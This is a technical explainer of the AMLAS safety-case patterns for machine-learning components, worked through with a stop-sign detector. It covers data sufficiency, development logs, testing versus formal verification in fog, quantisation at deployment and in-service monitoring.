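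The merger also means that the detector can no longer report which animal is on the sign. This may be harmless if the car responds to all five signs in the same way. The system's engineers would need to confirm that, and the component description in C1.3 would need to include the change.

Counting the images of each sign in the Highway Code would also have revealed the UK signs missing from the German dataset. A team that counts only the classes already in its data would not notice their absence.

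Having equal numbers of images of each sign is a poor measure of whether there is enough data, since five images of each would satisfy DR4. Paterson and colleagues say that balance requirements should ensure enough samples of each class to satisfy the ML safety requirements. For the stop-sign detector, a justified minimum number of stop-sign images would serve that purpose better.

### The size of the DR5 grid

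The combinations of conditions in MLR2 form a grid that the data has to fill. Three of the six features have four possible values each and the other three have three, so the number of cells is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

This grid covers only one kind of sign. Paterson and colleagues define completeness across all classes, and an example from Hawkins and colleagues has 43 classes of road sign. With 43 classes, the DR5 grid would have 74,304 cells.

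To check DR5, Paterson and colleagues record the value of every feature for each image and find too few images with high levels of rain. This check treats each feature separately, which is much easier to satisfy than DR5. Four well-chosen images can include every value of all six features but leave 1,724 of the 1,728 cells empty. Heavy rain accounts for 432 cells, and the team could add thousands of heavy-rain images without filling most of them if every image showed an undamaged sign in normal light.

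DR5 requires only viable combinations, so someone has to decide which ones to exclude. Oncoming headlights cause glare at night. If an engineer assumed that glare comes only from the sun and excluded it in the dark, that would remove 432 cells and leave 1,296, and the detector would have no training for glare at night. The validation results should list each excluded cell and the reason for leaving it out.

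Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They expect validation to identify the gaps and explain why these do not make the resulting system unsafe. The evidence for G3.5 is therefore more useful as a list of gaps with reasons than as a statement that DR5 is met. DR5 also sets no minimum number of images per cell, so a single photograph would fill a cell.

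The synthetic rain also affects relevance. DR1 requires images to represent those from the vehicle's camera, so the team has to show that images with computer-generated rain do. Ashmore and colleagues call it an open challenge to show that synthetic data reflects the real world rather than quirks of the simulation. If all the heavy-rain images in both the training and the test data come from one program, a detector could learn to handle that program's rain and still fail in a real storm.

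The grid omits some relevant conditions. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish environmental conditions, such as a fly on the lens, from failures elsewhere in the system, such as a cracked lens. DR5 covers weather, light and the state of the sign, but Hawkins and colleagues include sensor failure in their definition of robustness. A team following the guidance would therefore also need data on sensor failure, or an explanation of how the system protects the model from it.

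### The Stage 4 pattern

G4.1 is the claim that the development of the learnt model is sufficient. Its context C4.1 identifies the model [V]. Strategy S4.1 divides the argument between the model's test results and how the developers produced it. C4.2 lists the constraints they worked under, such as cost and computing resources.

On the first branch, G4.2 is the claim that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. The internal test results [X] support it. The developer explains in justification J4.1 why those results are good enough.

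J4.1 often needs more than a single overall score. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that refers patients with retinal disease. Treating an urgent case as routine does more harm than many other errors, so they compare how often the model and human experts make that error. The model made it 13 times, while one specialist made it 20 times on the same cases.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions generate its training data. It keeps the four data properties but replaces the three data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. In the paper's example, the model passes the internal test, but important doubts remain.

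The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The last column of the table covers missions that begin close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Limit | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500 trials) | Targeted verification (250 trials) |
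|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues take the internal results to indicate that the model meets its requirements. A completed J4.1 would have had to address two weaknesses in these results. First, with 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below the limit. Second, the time limit applies to each mission, but the result is an average, and an average of 15.94 is possible even if many missions exceed 20.

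The targeted trials exposed a real failure, because an average of 23.48 means at least some missions broke the limit. The success rate of 57.6% is less conclusive, because 250 trials are too few to rule out chance. The internal test had placed every object at random, so it did not concentrate on starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise the team to return to Stage 3 and reconsider all three plans.

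### What the model development log can show

In the other branch of the Stage 4 pattern, G4.3 is the claim that the development approach is sufficient, and it has three sub-goals. The pattern has no G4.4.

| Goal | What must be appropriate | What the developers record |
|---|---|---|
| G4.5 | The type of model | Why they expect this type to satisfy the ML safety requirements |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters | How they chose and tuned them |
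| G4.7 | The development process | Their decisions at each iteration, and why the software tools are suitable |

The evidence for all three is the model development log [U]. AMLAS requires the log to document and justify every key decision and explain how each affects performance or robustness. For example, an entry might state that the developers set a classification threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a certain number.

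The log first appeared in the 2020 patterns. Developers often adjust models by hand without keeping a systematic record. Picardi and colleagues considered this unacceptable for safety-related systems, so they introduced the log. They describe it as evidence that the developers acted on the problems they found, such as overfitting.

That is a claim about what the developers did. G4.5 to G4.7 are claims that their choices were appropriate, which is harder to establish. A log can show that the team considered a risk and chose a response, but to show that the response worked, it must also refer to measurements taken before and after the change.

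A developer may also forget to log a failed experiment, or write the reason for a choice only after seeing that it worked. Dated entries make both problems easier to detect, especially if a reviewer can compare them with version-control records and settings that the training software saved automatically. Even an accurate log contains no results for alternatives that nobody tried.

G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 all depend on the same log, so an unreliable log weakens all three. In the process Picardi and colleagues proposed, people produced the assurance evidence by examining the log and the development process, preferably independently of development. The AMLAS pattern instead refers directly to the log, and Stage 4 has no separate activity for checking it. A team could restore that check by adding an independent reviewer's report as evidence under each goal.

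The number of candidate models tested is one of the most useful facts a log can contain. Suppose a team tests 100 candidates on 1,000 frames that each contain a stop sign, and every candidate has a true detection rate of 94%, just below the 95% in SR1. Each has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 95% by luck, so about ten would appear to comply. A reader who sees only the winning result in [X] would not know that it was selected from 100 candidates.

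Repeated testing also makes the internal test data less independent. Hawkins and colleagues forbid developers to use this data when creating a candidate model. But in one of their examples, the developers study the test images that a model got wrong, find that bright sunlight is the problem and collect more images taken in those conditions. The test set has then influenced the next model. Developers should record each such use in the log so that a reader can judge how much weight G4.2 deserves.

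For reinforcement learning, Imrie and colleagues add the reward function to the log. Their vehicle loses 0.1 points for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision, so one collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in the zone. Recording these numbers lets a safety engineer question them. Only tests of the vehicle's behaviour can show whether it has learned an unsafe way to earn a high reward.

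### The choice of YOLO and the final model

Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because other teams have used it successfully for autonomous driving. They record the choice in the log, along with YOLO's known benefits and problems. Success elsewhere is a sensible reason to try YOLO, but G4.5 concerns the safety requirements for this car, and that success does not show that YOLO can meet them.

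The log entry should address how small distant signs appear in the image. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. A sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away would be about 16 pixels wide in the image, or about 5 if the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide before detection. To support G4.5, the developers would need evidence that this version of YOLO can detect such small signs.

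Paterson and colleagues also suggest starting from a model trained for an autonomous truck, to save time and computing costs. They reason that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes, so the truck model's weights should be close to those the car needs. The log can record this belief, but it would need to be tested.

This choice also affects the data argument. The truck's training data has influenced the new model but is not part of the development data [N], so G3.4 to G3.7 do not cover it. If the truck data contained poor labels, the detector could inherit the problem even if the Stage 3 argument were sound. The team would need to bring that data into the Stage 3 argument, or show that further training had removed its harmful effects.

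Training then produces many candidate models, and several satisfy both SR1 and SR2. Paterson and colleagues propose plotting the candidates' missed and false detections and selecting a Pareto-optimal model. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign | Frames with a false sign | Pareto-optimal |
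|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% | Yes |
| B | 4% | 0.3% | Yes |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% | No, because B is better on both |

The developers can use the plot to eliminate C, but not to choose between A and B. On an empty road at 30 frames per second, A would report about 14 false signs a minute and B about 5. However, A would miss half as many real signs as B. The better choice depends on how the car combines frames and how much harm each type of error causes, which the developers may not know. Hawkins and colleagues add that the right trade-off may differ between rural and urban roads. The justification in the log therefore needs input from the system's safety engineers.

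The proposed plot also leaves out SR3, the limit on position error. A and B could both be Pareto-optimal for missed and false detections while one of them places signs several metres from their true position. The team should measure position error for every candidate before choosing.

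## The patterns for verification and deployment

By the end of Stage 4, the developers have chosen one model and tested it themselves. In Stage 5, verifiers check the model against each ML safety requirement using inputs the developers never saw. In Stage 6, engineers install the model in the vehicle and argue that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements.

### The Stage 5 pattern

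The top goal, G5.1, is the claim that the model satisfies one ML safety requirement. The stop-sign detector has two such requirements, MLR1 (a mean average precision of at least 0.90) and MLR2 (the same score across a list of conditions such as rain and fog).

The team can support G5.1 by testing, formal verification, or both. Testing means running the model on the verification data [P] and measuring how well it performs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property for every input in a defined range.

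| Goal | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Verification log [AA] |
| G5.3 | The model satisfies the requirement on the test data | G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 |
| G5.5 | The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement | Test results [Z] |
| G5.6 | The test platform is representative enough of the operational platform | None in the 2021 guidance |
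| G5.9 | The test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement | Verification log [AA] |
| G5.4 | Formal verification demonstrates the formally specified properties | G5.7 and G5.8 |
| G5.7 | The results prove that the properties hold in the model | Formal results [Z] |
| G5.8 | The formal model is representative enough of the real model and its environment | None in the 2021 guidance |

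Strategy S5.1 offers a choice between testing (G5.3) and formal verification (G5.4). Hawkins and colleagues define the choice as "at-least-1", so a team may use either or both. The team may also use other verification methods under S5.1 if it adds an argument and evidence for each. In justification J5.1, the team explains why its combination of methods is sufficient.

J5.1 matters most when a team omits either the testing leg or the formal verification leg. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) explains that a user can remove the unwanted leg from the diagram by clicking on the choice symbol. A reader of the finished argument then has only J5.1 to explain the omission.

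Testing alone can miss unsafe regions, as an example from Hawkins and colleagues shows. A neural network predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. Verifiers test it at evenly spaced values and find it safe at all but three points. The results do not show how far the unsafe region extends around each of the three, so the verifiers may need more data there. Other unsafe regions could lie entirely between the test points. A proof can cover every value in a range, which is the main reason to add a formal leg.

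### What G5.2 requires

G5.2 is outside the choice, so the team has to support it whichever leg it uses. The verification log [AA] records how the team kept the verification data away from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see that data are likely to work around particular samples instead of improving the model in general.

Under AMLAS, the degree of independence between development and verification should match how critical the model is. For a low-risk model, separate data may be enough. For a high-risk one, the data might come from different hospitals, and the verifiers might belong to another team or organisation.

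Paterson and colleagues still describe a verification log in their text, but their diagram calls artefact [AA] a "verification data justification". The new name could mislead a team into recording only why the images are difficult enough. That would support G5.9, but it would not show that the developers never saw the images, which the team also needs to record.

Independence is also hard to maintain when a model fails, because the verifiers have to tell the developers enough about the failure to fix it. Once the developers know which images caused the failure, those images are no longer independent evidence about the next version, so the verifiers have to replace them.

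Even with new images, a version that falls just short of a requirement can pass by luck. If each version has a 10% chance of doing so, like the candidates in the Stage 4 example, five attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one pass. The log should therefore include every attempt and its result.

### The test leg

G5.3 is almost the same claim as G5.5, but it adds two conditions for trusting a good result, namely that the data was suitable (G5.9) and that the test computer behaves like the one in the car (G5.6).

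#### G5.9 and the choice of test data

Paterson and colleagues want verifiers to collect data with an "adversarial mindset", looking for realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail. For the stop-sign detector, they add images at the extremes of each condition in MLR2 and images of combinations that trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where no photographs exist, they add the missing features to other images.

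A test set with many hard cases makes an overall score difficult to interpret. Suppose half of 1,000 test frames are clear and half are difficult, and the detector finds the sign in 98% of the clear frames and 80% of the difficult ones. It scores 89% overall and fails the 95% limit. If only 5% of frames on real roads are difficult, it would score about 97% there and pass, but it would still miss the sign in one out of five difficult frames, such as those in fog. The team should report results for each condition separately and explain in [AA] which conditions have to meet the limit.

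Hawkins and colleagues require the results to show coverage of the conditions and their combinations, which takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, verifiers would need to test it on 59 images of different signs without a miss. Testing all 1,728 combinations in MLR2 this way would take 101,952 images.

No team is likely to collect that many, so the verifiers have to explain in the log how they chose a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues mention two tools that could help. DeepXplore looks for unusual inputs by recording which of a network's neurons fire, and DeepRoad generates realistic driving scenes to find inconsistent behaviour. The number of neurons that fire has no fixed relation to safety, so a high figure from DeepXplore would not be enough to support G5.9. DeepXplore is more useful for finding images to examine more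 closely.

#### What G5.6 would need

Verifiers often test a model on a powerful office computer, while the car runs it on a small, low-power processor. G5.6 is the claim that this hardware difference is not important. The 2021 guidance states that the claim needs evidence but leaves the developer to construct the argument for it.

For the stop-sign detector, the team could first list the differences between the two platforms, including the processor, the software library, the number format, and the steps that resize an image before detection. The team would then run the same images on both platforms and check whether the differences in bounding boxes and confidence scores fall within a limit it had set beforehand.

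Stored images test only part of the platform. On the road, frames arrive from a live camera at a fixed rate, and a slow processor may drop some of them. Evidence for G5.6 should therefore include a test with the real camera and processor running at full speed, or the team should state that it has left this test to Stage 6.

### The formal leg

G5.4 is the claim that the model has certain formally specified properties. Context C5.2 lists the properties, and justification J5.2 explains why they represent the intent of the ML safety requirement well enough. C5.2 has no artefact letter, so a reviewer cannot trace the properties back to an activity by looking up a label. Hawkins and colleagues expect the verification log to document the translation from ordinary language into formal properties. If C5.2 cited that log entry, the reviewer could trace the properties.

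Formal verification works best when a network's inputs have a clear physical meaning. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft how to steer clear of collisions. Researchers used a mathematical solver to check that a neural-network version gives consistent alerts. Its inputs are a few quantities such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write a safety property directly in terms of them.

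A useful property is much harder to write for the stop-sign detector because its inputs are pixel values. Many tools can prove local robustness, meaning that the output for one image does not change as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a result, for example with a limit of 0.06 on each pixel, is little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Rain changes some pixels by far more than 0.06, and it does so in patterns.

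#### What G5.8 would need

A verification tool analyses a mathematical model of the network, so its proof applies to the real network only if the model matches it. The 2021 guidance also leaves the argument for this match (claim G5.8) undeveloped.

As part of the evidence, the team would have to show that the tool analysed a network with the same weights as model [V], and that the analysis covered any steps that turn the network's raw output into boxes. The team would also need to address rounding, because a proof may treat arithmetic as exact while hardware rounds its results.

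Network size is another reason to simplify. Paterson and colleagues report that formal methods require too much computation for the networks in many industrial applications. A team could verify a smaller network, or the same network with smaller images, but it would then have to show that the result also holds for the real detector, which could be as difficult as verifying the detector itself.

The other part of the evidence concerns the environment. If the proof uses artificial fog, the team needs to compare it with real fog. It could photograph the same signs on clear and foggy days, add artificial fog to the clear photographs, and check whether the detector responds the same way to both sets of foggy images.

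### The fog example

Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in Paterson and colleagues' example. To show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver, they propose using a tool called DeepCert to find the level of fog at which the detector stops meeting MLR1.

The verification tool needs a mathematical model of fog with a single adjustable level, ε. It joins this model to the neural network and treats the two as one function of ε. For each image in the verification set, the tool can then search for a fog level that changes the classification. If it proves that there is none below a certain value of ε, the guarantee includes levels that nobody tested.

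Paterson and colleagues illustrate the outcome with a plot of mean average precision against the level of fog, ε. The plot does not come from a real detector. The score falls as the fog thickens, and drops below the 0.90 threshold in MLR1 when ε is greater than 0.5. They conclude that the detector meets its robustness requirements if 0.5 is above the level of fog expected in normal operation.

#### The plot and the proof

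The example's two kinds of evidence belong in different legs of the argument. The plot belongs under G5.5 because it shows test results. A verifier calculates mean average precision by running the detector on a set of images at chosen fog levels. The proof about classifications belongs under G5.7. The figure of 0.5 comes from the plot, so it lacks the certainty of a mathematical proof.

Proving that fog never changes a classification would not establish MLR1 either. Suppose a verification set has 1,000 images with one stop sign each, and the tool proves that fog up to level 0.5 never changes the label "stop sign". Fog could still shift the detector's boxes. If 200 boxes moved so far that they no longer counted as correct, neither recall nor average precision could exceed 0.80, and the detector would fail MLR1 even though every label was correct.

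The reverse can also happen. A detector that missed five of 100 signs because of fog, but found the other 95 without any false reports, would have an average precision of 0.95 and still meet MLR1. Neither property implies the other, so a team cannot substitute the proof for the score.

*DeepCert* (2021) describes a method for image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. A detector also has to find where each object is, and may find nothing. The paper also leaves to future work changes that affect only part of an image, such as raindrops on a lens. Two of the six conditions in MLR2, an obscured sign and a damaged sign, are changes of this kind.

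#### How much fog is 0.5?

Paterson and colleagues' conclusion depends on whether 0.5 is more fog than the car will normally encounter. MLR2 describes fog only as none, low, medium or high, without relating these levels to the numerical scale.

A simple model of fog shows why the connection matters. Suppose level ε means that each pixel is a mixture, with a share ε of plain grey and a share 1 − ε of the original colour. In real fog of even density, the share of grey increases with the distance d to the object:

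ε = 1 − e^(−βd)

The number β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the original light gets through, which makes it about 3/β.

SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign within 80 metres. For a sign at that distance, a level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. In thicker fog, with a visibility of 100 metres, the level at 80 metres would be about 0.91 and would fall to 0.5 only when the car was about 23 metres from the sign.

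If the fog model worked this way, a detector that failed above 0.5 would cope with light fog but not thick fog, at least at the distance SR1 requires. A different fog model would give different figures, but the safety case would still have to convert ε into a visibility that a safety engineer can compare with the description of the operating environment [B].

The comparison with a human driver is also missing. Meeting MLR1 in fog shows that the detector reaches a fixed score, but the original objective concerned how well people see. To support that objective, the team would need results from competent drivers looking for the same signs at the same fog levels.

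### What J5.2 has to bridge

In the fog example, J5.2 would have to connect a statement about labels on particular images to a requirement for the detector's overall performance on the road.

| What the proof covers | What the requirements concern | What J5.2 would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The label given to an image | Finding each sign, placing its box and avoiding false reports | Properties about boxes, and about images without a stop sign |
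| The images that the tool checked | The images that the car will encounter | Reasons why the checked images represent the others |
| Levels of artificial fog | Real fog on UK roads | A conversion from ε to visibility, with evidence from real fog |
| Fog alone | Fog together with rain, glare, darkness or damage | Proofs or tests for the combinations in MLR2 |

This is a lot to assert in a justification, which in GSN has no evidence beneath it. In the test leg, the corresponding claim is a goal, G5.9, and the verification log supports it. A team that relies on formal verification would do better to turn the content of J5.2 into a goal as well, so that reviewers can see the evidence and challenge it.

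#### A property closer to the requirement

The team would need less argument to connect the proof to the safety requirement if it chose a different property to prove. For each verification image with a stop sign, the team could use the tool to try to prove that the detector still reports the sign, in the right place and above the deployed confidence threshold, at every fog level up to 0.5.

Suppose the tool proved, for 960 out of 1,000 images with a stop sign, that the detector finds the sign at any fog level up to 0.5. Recall on the 1,000 images would then be at least 96% within that range, even if the fog level differed from one image to the next. For images without a stop sign, the tool could try to prove that the detector reports none. These results would relate directly to SR1 and SR2, which limit missed and false detections. The team would still have to show that the images and the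 artificial fog were realistic.

Research on formal verification has begun to address object detectors. Paterson and colleagues note that the accuracy of the boxes strongly affects MLR1, and propose verifying it with a method from *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, a 2024 paper by Raviv, Elboher and colleagues. They describe the method as a way to prove that small variations in the input will not make a model misdetect an object. Such a proof is much more relevant to the stop-sign detector than one about labels. But "small variations in the input" may again mean small changes to pixels, in which case their relation to fog would still have to be justified in J5.2. Paterson and colleagues do not apply the method in their example, so it remains a suggestion for filling in G5.4.

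Given these limits, testing has to provide most of the support for G5.1 in a case like this. J5.1 could present formal verification as a supplement that covers fog levels between those tested, for a limited set of images.

### The two published forms of Stage 6

After a model passes verification, engineers still have to put it on a processor, connect it to a camera and pass its outputs to the software that controls the car. Both forms of the Stage 6 pattern have the same top goal, G6.1, the claim that the deployed component satisfies its allocated safety requirements, but they support it in different ways.

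| Subject | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the assumed and actual platform | No goal | G6.2: the differences do not compromise the safety requirements |
| Integration testing | G6.2: the integrated component satisfies its requirements in a set of operational scenarios | G6.3: testing shows that the deployment is sufficient, because the tests are adequate (G6.5) and the component passes them (G6.6) |
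| Use of a simulator | G6.5: the simulation represents the real system well enough | No goal |
| Expected errors | G6.6: the system design can tolerate them, through monitoring (G6.8) and an acceptable response (G6.9) | No goal |
| Safety in service | G6.3: the requirements remain satisfied, supported by G6.6 and by observed behaviour (G6.7) | G6.4: a through-life process manages any violation of the deployment assumptions |

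The two forms use the same numbers for different claims. G6.2 concerns the behaviour of the integrated component in the 2021 guidance and hardware or software changes in the 2025 paper. The artefact letters also differ, with [DD] referring to the erroneous behaviour log in 2021 and the deployment assumptions log in 2025.

The 2021 text also has a copying error. Its instructions for filling in the deployment pattern repeat the inputs and output of the verification activity from Stage 5. A team that followed the instructions literally would produce the verification argument again.

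York's material does not make it obvious which form a new project should follow. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Download AMLAS* offers a single PDF without stating its version, and York's October 2025 brochure still describes testing against operating scenarios, as the 2021 form does. The tool York released in May 2022 follows version 1.1 of the guidance. A safety case should name the edition it uses, since "G6.2" alone is ambiguous.

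#### What the 2021 form makes explicit

The 2021 form begins with the behaviour of the whole system. An operational scenario is a realistic sequence of events, such as a car changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. The team runs the system through a set of these scenarios and checks that it meets the system safety requirements [A]. In Justification J6.1, the team explains how it chose the scenarios and why they represent what the system may encounter in service.

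Hawkins and colleagues allow several kinds of integration test, including simulation, tests with real hardware in a simulated environment, and shadow deployment, where the new system runs alongside an existing one without controlling anything. They prefer the real system or real hardware where possible. The pattern includes G6.5 because simulators often represent sensor noise badly, for instance reflections that confuse a laser scanner.

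The strongest feature of the 2021 form is that it treats errors as part of normal operation. SR1 allows a detector to miss a stop sign in 5% of frames, and SR2 allows it to report a false one in almost 1%. The team predicts these errors from its test results and lists them in the erroneous behaviour log [DD], together with faulty inputs that might reach the model from elsewhere. Justification J6.2 explains why the list is complete enough, and G6.6 is the claim that none of these errors will lead to a violation of the safety requirements.

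Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is 80% accurate on each frame. The car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, but errors in successive frames are not independent, as in Pai's aircraft example. Evidence for G6.9 therefore has to cover how errors cluster.

The 2021 guidance discusses whether the target hardware is suitable, for example whether it has enough computing power for a complex network, but its pattern has no separate goal for this. So a team could fill in the whole diagram without comparing the platform the developers assumed with the one in the car.

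Scenario tests may not reveal such a difference either. Suppose a software change reduces the detector's success rate from 96% of frames to 93%, below the limit in SR1. The car would probably still stop correctly in 20 test drives, because each approach to a sign gives the detector many chances to detect it. Only a test that counted individual frames would clearly show the drop.

#### What the 2025 form makes explicit

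The 2025 form begins with the developers' assumptions about deployment. The deployment assumptions log records the expected hardware, sensors, software libraries and kinds of model input. G6.2 then requires an account of every difference between this log and the actual platform. The integration test plan also becomes evidence in its own right, so a reviewer can judge whether the tests were adequate separately from whether the component passed.

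The tests have a narrower purpose than in 2021. Paterson and colleagues use them to check that the platform has not harmed the model's performance. They place system-level testing outside AMLAS because it applies to any safety-related component. This division is reasonable, but it makes the component's safety case depend more on the safety case for the whole car.

G6.4 covers the period after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring that would support it. Online monitoring checks the component while it operates, so that the system can switch to a backup or a safer mode if necessary. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the wider environment or organisation that make the safety requirements out of date. In one AMLAS project on prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. In one case, the software correctly classified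 a scan as positive but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis behind Stage 1.

The diagram has no evidence beneath G6.4, only the assumptions log as context. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the log can also show that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. A list of assumptions can show what the team decided to monitor, but not that the monitors work or that the car responds safely. The 2021 form has goals for both, G6.8 and G6.9.

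The 2025 form also has no goal for errors that occur while every assumption holds. For example, the detector could miss a sign in 14 consecutive frames on a clear day without any deployment assumption being violated, and G6.4 would not apply. A team using the 2025 form should add the 2021 goals G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9 under different numbers, or refer to the part of the vehicle's safety case that covers these errors.

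### The TensorFlow Lite example

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the newer form with a change of software library. Their developers train the stop-sign detector with TensorFlow, a common machine learning library. The car has the processor the developers expected, but that processor needs TensorFlow Lite, a smaller version for devices with limited computing power.

Converting the detector involves quantisation, which stores its weights with less precision. Typically, 8-bit integers replace 32-bit numbers, so each weight can take only 256 values. If the weights in one part of the network lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can change a weight by up to 0.004. There may be millions of these small changes across the network.

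In the table, the processor, the two libraries and the repeated verification come from Paterson and colleagues. The other details are illustrative.

| Element | Filled in for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| C6.1, deployment assumptions log [DD] | The specified processor, TensorFlow, 30 frames per second, visibility of at least 350 metres |
| C6.2, platform specification [EE] | The same processor, TensorFlow Lite, quantised weights |
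| Sn6.1, deployment validation report [FF] | The hardware matches the log, but the library and the weights differ |
| Sn6.2, integration test plan [GG] | Repeat the verification tests on the car's processor, with limits taken from SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| Sn6.3, integration test results [HH] | Results for each of the three requirements |
| C6.5, deployment assumptions log [DD] | The assumptions that the car must monitor, including visibility |

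#### The evidence for G6.2

The validation report identifies the change of library, but G6.2 also requires the team to show that the change does no harm. That evidence comes from the integration tests, which belong to a different branch of the argument, under G6.3. In the AMLAS process, the team validates the platform before it runs those tests, so the first version of the report can only list the differences. The team would need to add the test results later, or G6.2 would have no evidence about the effect of quantisation.

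#### Why the tests should use SR1

Paterson and colleagues test the quantised detector against SR1, SR2 and SR3 rather than MLR1 alone. This is sensible because mean average precision can miss damage from quantisation. Suppose the car discards any box with a confidence score below 0.50, and quantisation lowers every score by 0.02. The boxes stay in the same order, so average precision does not change, but the car now discards every stop sign that used to score between 0.50 and 0.52. If distant signs tend to have low scores, they would be lost first.

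The test also has to be large enough to detect a small loss. If the quantised detector found the sign in 95.2% of 10,000 frames, it would appear to meet SR1, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94.8% to 95.6% even if the frames were independent. Frames from the same approach to a sign are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Running both versions of the detector on the same images would be more informative. The team could then list the signs that only the original version finds and check whether they have something in common, such as distance or poor light.

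#### What repeating the tests leaves out

In Stage 3, the team accepted training images from a different camera because its performance was comparable to that of the car's camera. This comparability is an assumption about the target system, and Goal G6.5 is the claim that the integration tests are sufficient to check such assumptions. Stored images do not test the car's camera, so the test plan needs to include drives or track tests with the actual camera.

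The detector's processing speed also matters. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a detector that processes 30 frames per second has about 180 chances to find the sign. At 15 frames per second, it has about 90. The detector could still find the sign in 95% of the frames it processes, and so appear to meet SR1, while the car received half as many detections as its designers expected. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, in which the longest time a component takes must stay within a limit in every scenario.

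Paterson and colleagues propose rerunning the verification activities on the deployment hardware. This works for tests, but a formal proof about the original weights does not apply to the quantised ones, because they define a slightly different function. If the safety case includes a proof about the detector's behaviour in fog, the team has to either prove the property again for the quantised detector, using a tool that can represent its arithmetic, or remove the proof from the argument for the deployed component.

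#### Managing assumptions in service

For G6.4, the team has to decide what happens when an assumption fails on the road. In the fog example, the car would need a way to estimate visibility and a response when it falls below 350 metres, such as slowing down. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight, in which the car measures the light level and returns control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

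If such a monitor overestimates visibility, the car will continue at full speed with a detector that no longer meets its requirements. The team should test the monitor in real fog and report how often it makes this error. The monitor also has to react early enough for the driver to take over before the next junction.

Monitoring the detector's performance directly is harder. In a test, the verifier has a record of where every stop sign is, but a car on the road has no such record, so it cannot calculate the detector's recall. It must rely on indirect signs of failure, such as a stop sign on the map that the camera never detects, or a detection that appears and disappears from frame to frame. A map may be out of date and a flickering detection may be harmless, so the team would need evidence of how well these signals indicate real failures before using them to support G6.4.

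## How the six arguments join into one safety case

A finished AMLAS safety case is a single argument whose top claim, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements. The six patterns join at fixed points. At four of them, the lower argument directly supports the upper one, and at the other two, it gives reasons for trusting the model and the data that the upper argument refers to.

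### The joints

| Upper element | Lower element | Kind of link | Copies of the lower argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1, argument over development and deployment | G2.1, top of the requirements argument | Support | One |
| S1.1 | G6.1, top of the deployment argument | Support | One |
| G2.4, performance requirements | G5.1, top of the verification argument | Support, with multiplicity | One for each performance requirement |
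| G2.5, robustness requirements | G5.1 | Support, with multiplicity | One for each robustness requirement |
| Link from G2.2 to C2.2, the model [V] | G4.1, top of the learning argument | Assurance claim point | One |
| Link from G2.2 to C2.3, the data [N], [O] and [P] | G3.1, top of the data argument | Assurance claim point | One |

The text of the 2021 guidance mislabels one of the two patterns attached at the assurance claim points (ACPs). Hawkins and colleagues call both the "ML Data Argument Pattern", but the letters beside them, [W] and [R], show that one is the learning pattern.

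Only the verification argument repeats. If the team adds another type of requirement under S2.2, such as interpretability, each requirement of that type also needs a copy. The rule is therefore:

copies of the verification argument = number of ML safety requirements of all types

AMLAS always requires at least one performance and one robustness requirement, so a safety case needs at least two copies. The stop-sign detector has two, one for MLR1 and one for MLR2, so its safety case has seven arguments. If the team replaced MLR1 with separate requirements for missed signs, false signs and position, it would need four copies.

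Every copy of the verification argument uses the same goal numbers, so "G5.5" could refer to the test results for either requirement. AMLAS also has a single label, [CC], for the verification argument, however many copies there are. Adding the requirement's name, as in "G5.5-MLR2", tells the copies apart. These longer names would be particularly useful on the overview page of the University of York's AMLAS tool, which shows the whole argument across all the stages.

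The copies are not independent of each other. Each contains G5.2, the claim that verification was independent of development, and supports it with the same log [AA]. If a developer had seen the verification images, G5.2 would fail in every copy.

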